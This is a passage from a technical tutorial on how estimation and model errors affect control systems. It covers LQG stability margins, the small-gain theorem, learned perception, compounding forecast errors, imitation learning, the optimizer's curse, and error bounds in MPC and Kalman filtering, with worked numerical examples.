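One factor comes from the feedback rule and the other from the filter. Both are stable for every *f* and *d* above 2, so the combined system is stable on the assumed model. When *m* differs from its assumed value, the filter mispredicts the effect of the controller's action. The estimation error then depends on that action, and the expression no longer factors.

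The optimality theorem compares all controllers on a single model. It doesn't cover the stability margin, which depends on how a controller behaves across many neighbouring models. In Doyle's example, the optimal controller does not have the widest stability margin.

The law from the previous section, that the extra cost grows with the square of a small model error, also still holds. Mania and colleagues discuss the apparent conflict with Doyle. A gain margin has to hold uniformly over a class of errors, whereas their theorem allows each system its own limit on how large the error may be. For the last row of the table, a "small enough" excess in actuator strength means less than one part in ten thousand. Doyle's practical advice is that designers must check the margins of each design separately.

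### What a wider margin costs

Doyle also suggested a remedy, designing the filter as if the system had disturbances that it does not have. According to course slides from UC Berkeley (2016), the method called loop transfer recovery comes from this paper and a 1979 paper by Doyle and Stein. The fictitious disturbance has to enter at the same place as the control action. The filter's design then assumes that the actuator behaves erratically, so the filter gives less weight to its prediction of what the action did. In suitable systems, as the assumed disturbance grows, the margins approach those of a controller with access to the whole state.

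However, the filter then lets through more sensor noise. A variant of Doyle's example shows how much. Let *q* be 1, and let a real disturbance of intensity 1 enter through the actuator and reach only the second state.

| Disturbance the filter assumes (real value 1) | Stable range of actuator strength *m* | Average cost when *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 427 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 985 |
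| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.46 | 10,900 |

Widening the margin from about 8 per cent to more than 20 per cent in each direction more than doubles the cost, and the next step multiplies it by another 11. The second design is worth the extra 558 units if the actuator's strength may be off by 20 per cent, because the first could then become unstable, but it brings no benefit if engineers have measured the strength to within 5 per cent. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* makes a related point about controllers that learn their model from data. Fictitious noise protects a learner with a poor model, but it still worsens performance once plentiful data have made the model accurate.

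Robust control designs the controller to allow for possible errors in the model. H∞ control, for example, minimises the worst amplification from disturbances to deviations instead of the average cost. A companion method, μ-analysis, tests whether a loop stays stable for every model error in a stated set. When the assumed model is right, a robust controller that differs from the LQG controller must have a higher average cost than the LQG controller. The designer also has to estimate how wrong the model may be.

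### Errors that grow with the state

A loop copes well with an error whose size has a fixed limit. In the first example with *k* = 1.2 and prompt readings, suppose that the reading is off by an amount *e*(*t*), never more than 1 degree:

*x*(*t*+1) = −0.2 *x*(*t*) − 1.2 *e*(*t*).

The deviation eventually stays within 1.2/(1 − 0.2) = 1.5 degrees. This loop therefore amplifies a measurement error by a factor of at most *G* = 1.5, and a sensor bias of 1 degree shifts the temperature without making it unstable.

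Matters change when the error itself depends on the state. Suppose that the error is at most *a* + *S* × (largest deviation), and that the deviation is at most *b* + *G* × (largest error), where *b* is what would remain with perfect readings. Substituting the first limit into the second gives

largest deviation ≤ (*b* + *Ga*)/(1 − *GS*),

provided that *GS* is below 1. With *G* = 1.5, a slope *S* of 0.5 multiplies *b* + *Ga* by 4, a slope of 0.6 by 10 and a slope of 0.66 by 100. Once *GS* reaches 1, the two starting limits allow a deviation of any size, so no bound follows.

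Zames (1966) proved the small-gain theorem, which states that a closed loop is bounded if its open-loop gain is below 1, even if its parts are nonlinear or change over time. Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara state the discrete-time version, in which the product of the gains of two connected subsystems must be less than 1.

The same condition applies to the stale reading. Its error is *x*(*t*−1) − *x*(*t*), which equals *k* *x*(*t*−2), so the slope is *k*. For gains up to 1, the amplification *G* is exactly 1, and the condition *GS* < 1 becomes *k* < 1, the correct limit. The condition is often stricter than necessary because it ignores the direction of the error. With *k* = 1.2, it guarantees stability if the sensor exaggerates or understates every deviation by less than two-thirds. This limit is exact for exaggeration but too strict for understatement. If the sensor understates deviations by 90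 per cent, the controller still removes 12 per cent of the deviation at each step, so the loop is stable but slower.

Cameras with learned software produce errors of this kind because their estimates tend to get worse as a vehicle moves away from the places where engineers collected training images. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) defined *S* as the rate at which the error can rise with distance from the nearest training point. They proved a bound that holds only if *GS* is below 1 and the system stays within a set radius of its training data. They also showed that, for one class of loops, no better proof could remove the condition on *GS*, because whenever *GS* is 1 or more, some error function with the assumed slope prevents the system from settling at its target. Their example is a simple point mass under the usual optimal controller.

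### Treating a learned map as true

How much does certainty equivalence lose if the learned map has a known error bound? Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, answered this for a system with known linear dynamics that must follow a reference path. A learned map turns each camera image into a position, and a linear controller uses the position as if it were exact. The cost is the largest weighted tracking error or control input at any time, for the worst permitted path. Compared with the same controller under perfect perception,

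extra cost ≤ ε × (sensitivity of the loop).

Here ε is the map's largest error in the region where the map has been characterised. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a measurement error into tracking error and control effort, weighted as in the cost. It depends on the controller and the dynamics but not on the camera. The loss is proportional to the error, not to its square, because the cost is the largest deviation rather than an average of squared deviations.

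The bound holds only if the system stays inside the region, and a perception error could itself push the system out. Dean and Recht therefore require

ε ≤ (*r* − *r*ₘₐₓ)/*G*.

In this condition, *r* is the distance from the centre to the edge of the region, *r*ₘₐₓ is the farthest the system would get from the centre with perfect perception, and *G* is the amplification from measurement error to position. Perception errors of up to ε can add at most *G*ε to the system's distance from the centre, so *r*ₘₐₓ + *G*ε must not exceed *r*. If the map is reliable out to 10 metres, the planned path reaches 8 metres and *G* is 1.5, the map can be wrong by up to 1.33 metres. If the path reaches 9.5 metres, the limit falls to 0.33 metres. A controller can therefore use a less accurate map safely if it plans paths well inside the training region.

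The definition of ε must use the largest error because a loop can become unstable even when the average error is zero. Dean and Recht construct an unstable system whose map is exact throughout the region except at a single point, where it outputs zero, as it also does everywhere outside the region. The average error inside the region is zero. But when a reference path that stays inside the region leads the system through the bad point, the one false reading carries the system to the region's edge, and it then diverges. Test-set accuracy is an average, so it cannot guarantee that a loop like this is stable. A map that is more accurate on average can also be more sensitive to small changes in its input.

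Bounding the largest error takes far more data than bounding the average. Dean and Recht estimate position from an image by averaging the positions of similar training images, as measured by a second, noisy sensor. With *T* training images spread evenly over a region twice as wide as the ideal controller would use, the bound on how far the controller's performance falls short of the ideal controller's shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(*p*+4)), where *p* is the number of position coordinates that the image depends on. For a drone at fixed height, *p* is 2, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many images. With six coordinates, it would take about 1,000 times as many.

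In the paper's simulations, which used images from a driving simulator, a drone with a downward-facing camera trained by flying circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. It then followed a slightly flattened loop, 38 metres from the centre at its narrowest, without trouble. On a loop that came within 32 metres of the centre, it entered an area with little training data, where its position errors grew until it left the training region and became unstable. The map briefly worked again later, but the drone did not recover.

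A simulated car failed on a path that lay entirely within the well-sampled positions. A dashboard camera's image depends on the car's heading as well as its position, and the training drives had covered too few headings. The resulting errors pushed the car off its path and then out of the well-sampled region. A car using a mapping method that kept adding new images during the drive completed the same course.

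## How errors add up across inputs, time steps and candidate plans

Most control decisions depend on several estimates. The server hall's load forecast adds the heat from computing to the heat that comes in with the weather, and independent errors in the two partly cancel. A plan for the next day builds each hour's forecast on the one before, so errors can compound from hour to hour. A planner that compares plans estimates each plan's value, and choosing the plan with the best estimate favours plans whose errors make them look better than they are.

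### Several inputs to one estimate

Suppose a controller calculates a quantity *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each with a small error *e*ᵢ. The error in *y* is then roughly *a*₁*e*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*e*ₙ, where *a*ᵢ is the rate at which *y* changes with input *i*. Any biases add up in the same way. Squaring the sum, with the biases taken out, and averaging gives the variance of the error in *y*:

variance ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ.

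Here σᵢ is the spread of input *i*'s error, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of inputs *i* and *j*, and the last sum covers each pair once. The product ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ is the covariance of the two errors.

Suppose the hall's computing forecast has an error spread of 6 kW and its weather forecast has one of 8 kW. Both rates are 1 because the load is the sum of the two parts. If the errors are independent, the total spread is √(36 + 64) = 10 kW. If they are fully correlated, the covariance adds 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 to the variance, and the spread is 14 kW. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12.2 kW. Some correlation is plausible because server fans run faster in warm air, so an unforecast heatwave would raise both parts of the load.

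A controller that assumes the errors are independent orders 12.8 kW more than the forecast, which should leave a shortfall in 10 per cent of hours. If the errors are correlated and their combined spread is 14 kW, the same margin leaves a shortfall in 18 per cent of hours, and the average cost rises from 17.5 to 26.5 units. Most of that increase would remain even if the controller accounted for the correlation, because the best possible order would still cost 24.6 units on average.

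Correlated errors also limit the benefit of extra sensors. If *n* thermometers each have an error spread of 1 degree and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*. Averaging ten thermometers with independent errors reduces the spread to 0.32 degrees. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten reduces it to 0.61, and no number of thermometers can bring it below 0.55. Correlation helps when the controller needs the difference between two readings, because the shared part of the errors cancels. For example, fully correlated errors with spreads of 6 and 8 leave a spread of 2 in the difference.

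The variance formula approximates the calculation as a straight line, so it misses the bias that curvature causes. For example, fan power grows roughly with the cube of fan speed. If a speed estimate is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the power calculated from it is about 3 per cent too high on average.

The formula fails more badly when the controller acts on a threshold. Suppose the controller starts a backup chiller whenever its load estimate exceeds 115 kW. The action is constant on each side of the threshold, so its rate of change there is zero and the formula predicts no variation in the action. Yet if the true load is 100 kW and the estimate has a normal error with a spread of 10 kW, the chiller starts needlessly 6.7 per cent of the time. With a spread of 14 kW, it does so 14 per cent of the time. At a true load of 114 kW, it starts needlessly nearly half the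 time with either spread.

The shape of the error distribution also matters more here than it did for the size of the cooling order. With a true load of 100 kW and a spread of 10 kW, the chiller could start needlessly as much as 31 per cent of the time, depending on the distribution. To find the rate of wrong actions, an engineer therefore needs the probability that the estimate crosses the threshold, which the variance alone does not determine.

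### Forecasts built on forecasts

Errors in a chain of forecasts follow a simple recursion. Let *f* be the true rule that turns one state into the next and *g* the controller's model of it. After *k* steps the true state is *x* and the forecast is *x̂*, so the forecast's error after the next step is

*g*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*) = [*g*(*x̂*) − *g*(*x*)] + [*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)].

The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the model, and the second is the new error that the model makes in this step. Suppose the model multiplies any difference between two starting states by at most *L*, and its one-step error is at most ε. The error limit *e*(*k*) then obeys

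*e*(*k*+1) = *L* *e*(*k*) + ε.

Applying this repeatedly from a perfect start gives *e*(*k*) = ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*k*−1)), which equals ε(*L*^*k* − 1)/(*L* − 1) when *L* is not 1 and *k*ε when it is. An initial error *e*(0) adds *L*^*k* *e*(0). For ε = 0.01 and a perfect start, the limits are:

| Steps | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.0995 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
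| 100 | 0.1000 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

A more accurate model helps much less when *L* is above 1. Halving ε halves every entry in the table. With *L* = 1, this doubles the number of steps before the error limit reaches a given size, but with *L* = 1.1, it adds only about seven steps to a long forecast.

These limits assume that every one-step error is at its maximum size and in the same direction, as with a constant bias. Independent random errors partly cancel. If they have mean zero and a spread of 0.01, the spread after 50 steps is 0.023 for *L* = 0.9, 0.071 for *L* = 1 and 2.6 for *L* = 1.1. A small bias in a model can therefore affect a long forecast more than a larger random spread does.

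Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, apply the same recursion to learned models of networks, where the nodes might be software agents and tools. Some of these models predict both the state of the nodes and the links between them, so an error in one can cause an error in the other. If the two errors have growth factors *L*₁ and *L*₂ of their own, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ measure how strongly each contributes to the other, the combined growth factor is

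½[*L*₁ + *L*₂ + √((*L*₁ − *L*₂)² + 4*c*₁*c*₂)].

If both growth factors are 0.9 and both couplings are 0.2, the combined growth factor is 1.1. Two errors that would each level off alone can then grow together by 10 per cent per step. An engineer who checks the two parts of the model separately would miss this growth.

The recursion gives an upper limit that may be far above the actual error, so errors don't necessarily grow when *L* is above 1. In Song and Cai's simulations of seven network shapes, the estimated growth factors ranged from 8.7 to 225, yet the median error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. Five of the 21 runs diverged, but none of those was on the network with the highest factor.

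### From model error to the value of a plan

A planner also needs to know how far a model's errors can distort its estimate of a plan's total cost. Reinforcement-learning researchers, who study systems that learn from rewards or costs, call the standard answer the simulation lemma. Suppose a plan lasts *H* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for any state and action, the model's probability of any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. The proof compares two runs of the same plan, one in the model and one in reality:

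1. Both runs start in the same state. The proof can pair their random outcomes so that the next states agree with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. While the runs agree, the same pairing works at the next step. By the time they reach the state for step *t*, the probability that they have parted is at most (*t* − 1)ε.
3. The costs can differ only after the runs part, and then by at most 1 per step. The expected costs at step *t* therefore differ by at most (*t* − 1)ε.
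4. Adding up all *H* steps gives a difference of at most ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the estimated total cost of a 50-step plan may be wrong by up to 1.2 units out of a possible 50. For a 500-step plan, the limit is 125 units out of 500, so ten times as many steps allow about a hundred times as much error. Misjudging the cost of each step by up to δ adds at most δ*H* to the error, which grows only in proportion to the plan's length, *H*.

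The growth is quadratic because the two runs can stay apart until the end. If they always come back together within *m* steps, each separation can change the total by at most *m*, so the difference is at most about ε*mH*. A hall that returns to its target temperature after a disturbance is closer to this case, while a server that fails and stays off is closer to the quadratic one.

When a planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, that plan's true cost can exceed the best plan's by up to twice the maximum error in a single estimate. The planner may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by that maximum and overestimate the best plan's cost by the same amount. Song and Cai's bound on planning loss contains the same factor of 2.

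For a continuous state with no randomness, the lemma is often useless. A model that predicts the hall's temperature to within 0.01 degrees may never predict it exactly. The probability of an exact match is then zero, ε is 1, and the lemma puts no limit on the cost. The recursion in *L* can still give a useful limit because it uses the distance between two states and does not require them to match.

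### New measurements and direct forecasts

Taking a new measurement breaks the chain because the next forecast no longer starts from an old one. Suppose that *L* is 1.1, ε is 0.01 and each measurement is accurate to within 0.02. Without measurements, the error limit after 50 steps is 11.6, plus whatever the initial error adds. If the controller measures the state every five steps, the error never exceeds

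1.1⁵ × 0.02 + 0.01 × (1.1⁵ − 1)/0.1 = 0.093.

If the system measures at every step, the limit falls to 0.032. The measurements need to be reasonably current, because a late reading can destabilise the loop.

When the controller replans, it forecasts the next 50 steps, carries out only the first action, and then forecasts again from a new measurement. The later part of each forecast may still be badly wrong, but the controller replaces it before acting on it. Replanning helps little if the first action is hard to reverse, such as shutting down the servers, or if the later part of the forecast determines the first action. New measurements also do not undo the physical effects of earlier mistakes.

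Another remedy is to forecast several steps ahead directly, with a separate formula for each number of steps. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this with chaining one-step forecasts in linear systems and finds that the better choice depends on whether the latest reading contains all the information needed for the forecast.

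When it does, chaining wins. Take the system *x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + *w*(*t*), where *w* is a random disturbance with variance 1 and the forecaster has *N* past readings. No forecaster can predict the future disturbances. For a forecast five steps ahead, Somalwar and colleagues' formulas imply the following extra squared error when *N* is large:

- With *a* = 0.5, it is about 0.10/*N* for chained forecasts and 2.2/*N* for direct ones.
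- With *a* = 0.9, it is about 10.8/*N* for chained forecasts and 14.3/*N* for direct ones.

The chained method estimates the single number *a* from one-step changes and raises it to the fifth power. The direct method estimates *a*⁵ directly from data in which five disturbances have accumulated. In this one-variable system, the advantage of chaining disappears as *a* approaches 1.

The order reverses when a reading doesn't fully determine the state. If *a* is 0.9 and the sensor noise has the same variance as the state, half of any deviation in a reading is noise on average. The best one-step coefficient is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the best five-step coefficient is 0.9⁵ × 0.5 = 0.30. Chaining the one-step forecast five times gives 0.45⁵ = 0.02, because it discounts for sensor noise at every step although the forecast uses only one noisy reading. More data would not help, since the one-step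 coefficient is already correct for one-step forecasts.

Chaining one-step predictions can also make a deviation seem to last longer than it does. In one of Somalwar and colleagues' examples, the sensor gives a noisy reading of only one of two states. A deviation in the true system shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, but the one-step model learns a factor of 0.99. They also studied a compromise that keeps a one-step model but chooses its coefficients to minimise the error over the whole forecast. With unlimited data, its accuracy is between that of the other two methods or equal to one of them, whether or not the reading is complete.

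The choice of forecast can determine whether a control loop is stable. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a controller that planned 20 steps ahead from a noisy reading of one of two states. In one setting, only the direct forecasts produced a stable loop. Every method in these comparisons used only the latest reading. A forecaster that combines past readings, as the Kalman filter does, could recover some of the missing information and reduce the need for direct forecasts.

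More accurate forecasts also did not always lead to better control. When the simulated controller could observe both states, the direct method approached optimal control performance faster than the compromise method, even though its forecasts were less accurate.

### Actions that lead to unfamiliar states

So far, we have assumed that the one-step error ε has the same limit everywhere. But a learned system's mistakes can take it into situations where its next errors are larger, as happened to the simulated drone that left its training region.

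The best-known results on how errors add up over time come from imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much worse the learner can perform than the expert, and this limit grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result in a simpler form, in which a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets may make up to *T*²ε mistakes in a task of *T* steps.

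The argument resembles the one behind the simulation lemma. At each step, the learner has a probability of about ε of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in situations the expert never met, where its low error rate no longer applies, and it may be wrong at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later situations.

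Quadratic growth can actually occur. Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. The formula for the example matches a series of yes-or-no outputs in which one error makes all later outputs wrong until another error reverses them. For ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes.

The growth is linear when mistakes are easy to correct. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where ε is its error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. A car that drifts slightly within its lane has a small *u*, because a good driver can bring it back within a few steps. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as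 *T*, and the bound is again quadratic in *T*.

This result depends on the learner having a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which training only on recordings of the expert cannot guarantee. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In each round, the learner carries out the task, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds (the number needed grows roughly in proportion to *T*), at least one of the learned policies has an error rate in its own situations close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved on the collected data. That lowest rate may still be high if the learner is too simple for the task. The method also requires an expert who can label unfamiliar situations, and collecting those situations requires letting an imperfect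 learner act.

The quadratic limit is based on counting each action as either right or wrong. This suits a choice among a few options but not a steering angle or a cooling rate, which a learner almost never copies exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's actions can be close to the expert's on average while the probability of an exact match is zero. For such actions, the analysis has to cover how fast small differences can grow.

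Errors can grow exponentially with the number of time steps, even in a system that returns to rest when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, in some tasks, a learner imitating an expert does worse than the expert over *H* steps by at least a constant times 1.05^*H* times the best achievable training error, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^*H* is about 11 for 50 steps and 130 for 100. The result covers learners that see only expert data, do not know the system's dynamics and choose each action as a smooth function of the current state, possibly with noise that does not depend on the state.

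The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data. One version has these equations:

- System A: *x*₁ becomes 1.4*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ + *u*₁, and *x*₂ becomes −0.6*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ + *u*₂.
- System B: *x*₁ becomes −0.9*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ + *u*₁, and *x*₂ becomes 0.2*x*₂ + *u*₂.

Both systems settle at zero without any control. In the recordings that cover this part of the task, *x*₁ is always zero, and the expert sets *u*₁ to −0.6*x*₂ and *u*₂ to zero. The recordings therefore don't show how the expert would respond to a deviation in *x*₁. The expert for system A would add −1.4*x*₁ to *u*₁, and the expert for system B would add 0.9*x*₁.

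A learner that copies the recordings has to choose its own response *a* *x*₁. Each step then multiplies the deviation in *x*₁ by 1.4 + *a* in system A and by *a* − 0.9 in system B. Stability requires *a* to be between −2.4 and −0.4 in A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in B, so no value stabilises both. The best compromise, −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15 per cent per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert. The copied term −0.6*x*₂ makes system A dangerous because it cancels the influence of *x*₂ that had limited *x*₁.

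New measurements stop errors from growing only if the controller responds to them well. This learner measures the deviation at every step but responds to it wrongly, so its errors keep growing. In simulations of a task built this way, policies that carried out several actions before measuring again avoided the exponential growth, because the system settled on its own in the meantime. Ordinary training made the policy perform worse on the task even as its error on held-out expert data fell.

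Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable without control. They construct tasks in which errors can double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner uses, as long as it has only expert data. They also prove that if the expert's data is sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable, the exponential growth disappears and the limit on the learner's extra cost grows in proportion to *H*. In the example, a few recordings with *x*₁ slightly off zero would show which response the learner should copy. Data from an operator who never has to correct anything can therefore be poor training data for a controller that will need to make corrections.

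### Choosing the best-looking plan

Errors can mislead a planner even if the estimate for each plan is unbiased. Suppose that three plans would each save nothing compared with present practice, and that the estimates of their savings have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for any one plan averages zero, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can cause substantial disappointment when the planner learns the chosen plan's true value.

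The more plans the planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it chooses. If the plans are equally good, the average overestimate for the chosen plan is 1.54 with ten plans, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand. A longer search can therefore raise the chosen plan's estimated value without finding a better plan.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate does no harm when all the options are equally good, but it can when the planner compares that estimate with an option whose value it knows well. Suppose a fallback action is certain to save 1 unit, while each of the other plans still has a true value of zero. With three such plans, the highest estimate exceeds 1 in 40 per cent of cases, and the planner then gives up the 1 unit it would have saved. This happens in 82 per cent of cases with ten plans and is almost certain with a hundred.

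The winning plan's estimate exceeds its true value by less when the plans' true values differ, because more of its lead then comes from being better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of the paper's numbers, confirmed that this gap shrinks on average as the true values move further apart. If the true values of three plans are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's average estimate is 1.20 and its average true value is 0.60.

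Correlated errors also reduce the selection effect, although they increase the error in the hall's estimated total load. An error that all the plans share, such as the same wrong electricity price, raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it does not affect which plan is chosen. With three equally good plans and a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the selection effect falls from 0.85 to 0.42. The shared error can still distort a comparison with the fallback action.

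Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the planner would expect of such a plan before evaluating it. If the prior has mean *m* and spread τ, and the estimate's error has spread σ, the corrected value is

*m* + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − *m*).

This pulls, or shrinks, each estimate towards the prior mean, and noisier estimates move further. The fraction has the same form as the weight the Kalman filter gives a new reading.

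Shrinkage can change which plan ranks highest. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and spread 1. A familiar plan with an estimated value of 2 and an error spread of 0.5 has a corrected value of 1.6. An untried plan with an estimated value of 3 and an error spread of 2 has a corrected value of 0.6. If every estimate had the same error spread and the same prior, the ranking would stay the same, but the corrected values would still give a fairer comparison with the fallback action.

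If the prior and the error spreads are right, the corrected value is unbiased even for the chosen plan. This value is the average true value of a plan given all the estimates the planner has seen. Choosing a plan using those estimates adds no information, so it does not change that average.

The method therefore requires the typical value of such plans, how much their true values vary (τ) and how large the errors are (σ). If the errors are correlated, it also requires the correlations. Suppose both τ and σ are 1, but the planner uses 0.5 for σ. Shrinkage then reduces the overestimate in the three-plan example only from 0.60 to 0.36. Understating the forecast's spread thus weakens this correction as well as the safety margin.

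The planner may be able to learn the prior from the plans themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that both Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping article from the following year use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the prior's own parameters as unknown. In the simplest version, the variance of the estimates across plans is about τ² + σ², so subtracting a known σ² gives an estimate of τ². The standard error of the observed variance is about 14 per cent with a hundred plans but 100 per cent with three, so a planner comparing only three plans has to rely on experience from outside the comparison.

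A planner that searches through a learned model may compare thousands of action sequences, and the search can favour sequences whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Somalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers exploited their models' compounding errors in this way. When this happens, the selected plans have larger errors than a random sample of plans, so the error spread measured on a random sample is too small to use in the correction.

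Choosing the plan with the highest estimate can invalidate an error bound. If each plan's estimate has a 95 per cent chance of being no more than 1.64 units too high, and the planner chooses among ten equally good plans with independent errors, the chosen plan's estimate will exceed this limit 40 per cent of the time. Conformal bounds, which derive a limit from the sizes of past errors, have the same weakness if those errors come from plans that were not chosen for their high estimates. For the limit to hold for the chosen plan 95 per cent of the time, it would have to hold for each of the ten plans about 99.5 per cent of the time, which means raising it from 1.64 to 2.57 units.

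## Methods for bounding an estimate's error

The formulas so far have taken numbers such as ε, a model's largest one-step error, and σ, the spread of a forecast, as given. Several methods can supply them. Worst-case methods assume a limit on every disturbance and work out all the states that could result. Probabilistic filters calculate the variance of their own error. Conformal prediction takes its limit from a sorted list of past errors.

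### Worst-case sets

Suppose again that the hall's temperature deviation changes at each step by the controller's correction plus a disturbance. The disturbance never exceeds 0.5 degrees in either direction, and the deviation must stay within 3 degrees of the target. A worst-case method then works as follows:

1. It starts with the set of all deviations that are possible now.
2. It moves every point in the set as the model predicts, and widens the set by the largest disturbance.
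3. When a reading arrives, it keeps only the points that the reading allows. If the prediction allows 1 to 3 degrees and a sensor accurate to within 1 degree reads 3.2, the deviation must be between 2.2 and 3.
4. It shrinks the permitted range by the largest possible error and plans within what is left.

Engineers call the last step constraint tightening. It is common in model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan ahead and replans at every time step. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025) defines the tightened set as the points that stay permitted whichever error from the error set is added to them. If the assumptions hold, the true state always stays within its limits.

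The table shows how the possible error in the hall's temperature grows, in degrees above or below the plan, when the controller's temperature readings are exact.

| Steps ahead | Error if the plan ignores later corrections | Room left | Error if the plan includes them | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 10.0 | none | 0.81 | 2.19 |

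A planner that does not account for later corrections finds no acceptable plan longer than six steps, although the hall is easy to control. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) describes the usual remedy, applied to a two-wheeled balancing robot. The controller adds a correction to each planned action, proportional to the departure from the plan, so old errors shrink while new disturbances arrive. With the hall's gain of 0.618, 38 per cent of the old error remains after each step. The plan must also reserve enough cooling and heating capacity to correct half a degree per step.

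Sensor error leaves less room for the plan. If the sensor can be wrong by *V* degrees, the long-run error in the hall is 0.81 + *V* degrees, so a sensor accurate to within 1 degree leaves 1.19 degrees for the plan, and one that can be wrong by more than 2.19 degrees leaves none. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) has to assume that the tightened set is not empty at the start. The paper splits the estimation error into the effect of wrong model parameters, what remains of the initial error, and the sum of past disturbances.

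Like the limits for chained forecasts, these methods tend to be over-cautious because they allow for every disturbance pushing in the same direction. If the disturbances behind the table's 10-degree limit are independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, the deviation after 20 steps stays within about 2.5 degrees 95 per cent of the time. When there are several states, using simplified shapes makes the bounds even looser. For example, an upright square needs sides 1.41 times as long to contain a square turned by 45 degrees. If a method draws a new upright square after each of ten such turns, the final square's sides are 32 times too long, even though the true set stays the same size.

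Engineers sometimes give up part of the guarantee to make a controller less cautious. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) reports that the computed constraint tightening for a robot was "overly conservative" and replaces its constants with values fitted to simulation data. These values reduce the tightening, but they are only as reliable as the simulations, which had access to the robot's true state.

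Learned perception modules have no built-in limit on their error. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, estimate a limit that holds with high probability in a trusted region near the training data. They then calculate how far perception errors within this limit, together with bounded disturbances, could push the system off its path, and restrict the planner to paths that stay safe despite that deviation. In simulations of a car, a quadrotor and a robot arm, their method reached its goals safely, while planners that ignored the trusted region or the estimation error could be unsafe. The safety guarantee is probabilistic because it depends on the estimated limit.

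If an assumed limit is wrong, the computed bound is no longer guaranteed. For example, if somebody leaves a door open and the disturbance is 0.8 degrees at every step, the hall settles 1.29 degrees from the plan, beyond the computed 0.81 degrees. A sensor reading can sometimes reveal such a mistake. If the predicted deviation is between 1 and 3 degrees but a sensor assumed accurate to within 1 degree reads 4.5, no deviation is consistent with both, so at least one assumption is false, though the readings don't show which.

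### Filters that report their own error

The Kalman filter in the earlier worked case calculates an error variance along with each estimate. With a sensor variance of 4, this error variance is 1.56 after each reading, so the true state should be within 2.45 of the estimate 95 per cent of the time. This bound holds if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the filter has the right model and variances.

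A running system can test part of this by comparing each reading with its predicted value. In the example, the differences should have a variance of 2.56 + 4 = 6.56. The test squares each difference, divides the square by the expected variance and averages the results, which should be about 1. With 100 readings, a correct filter gives an average between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 per cent of cases. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) calls a filter optimistic, or overconfident, if its average is above the upper limit, and pessimistic if it is below the lower limit. The earlier filter that assumed a sensor variance of 1 instead of 4 would average 2.66 and clearly fail the test.

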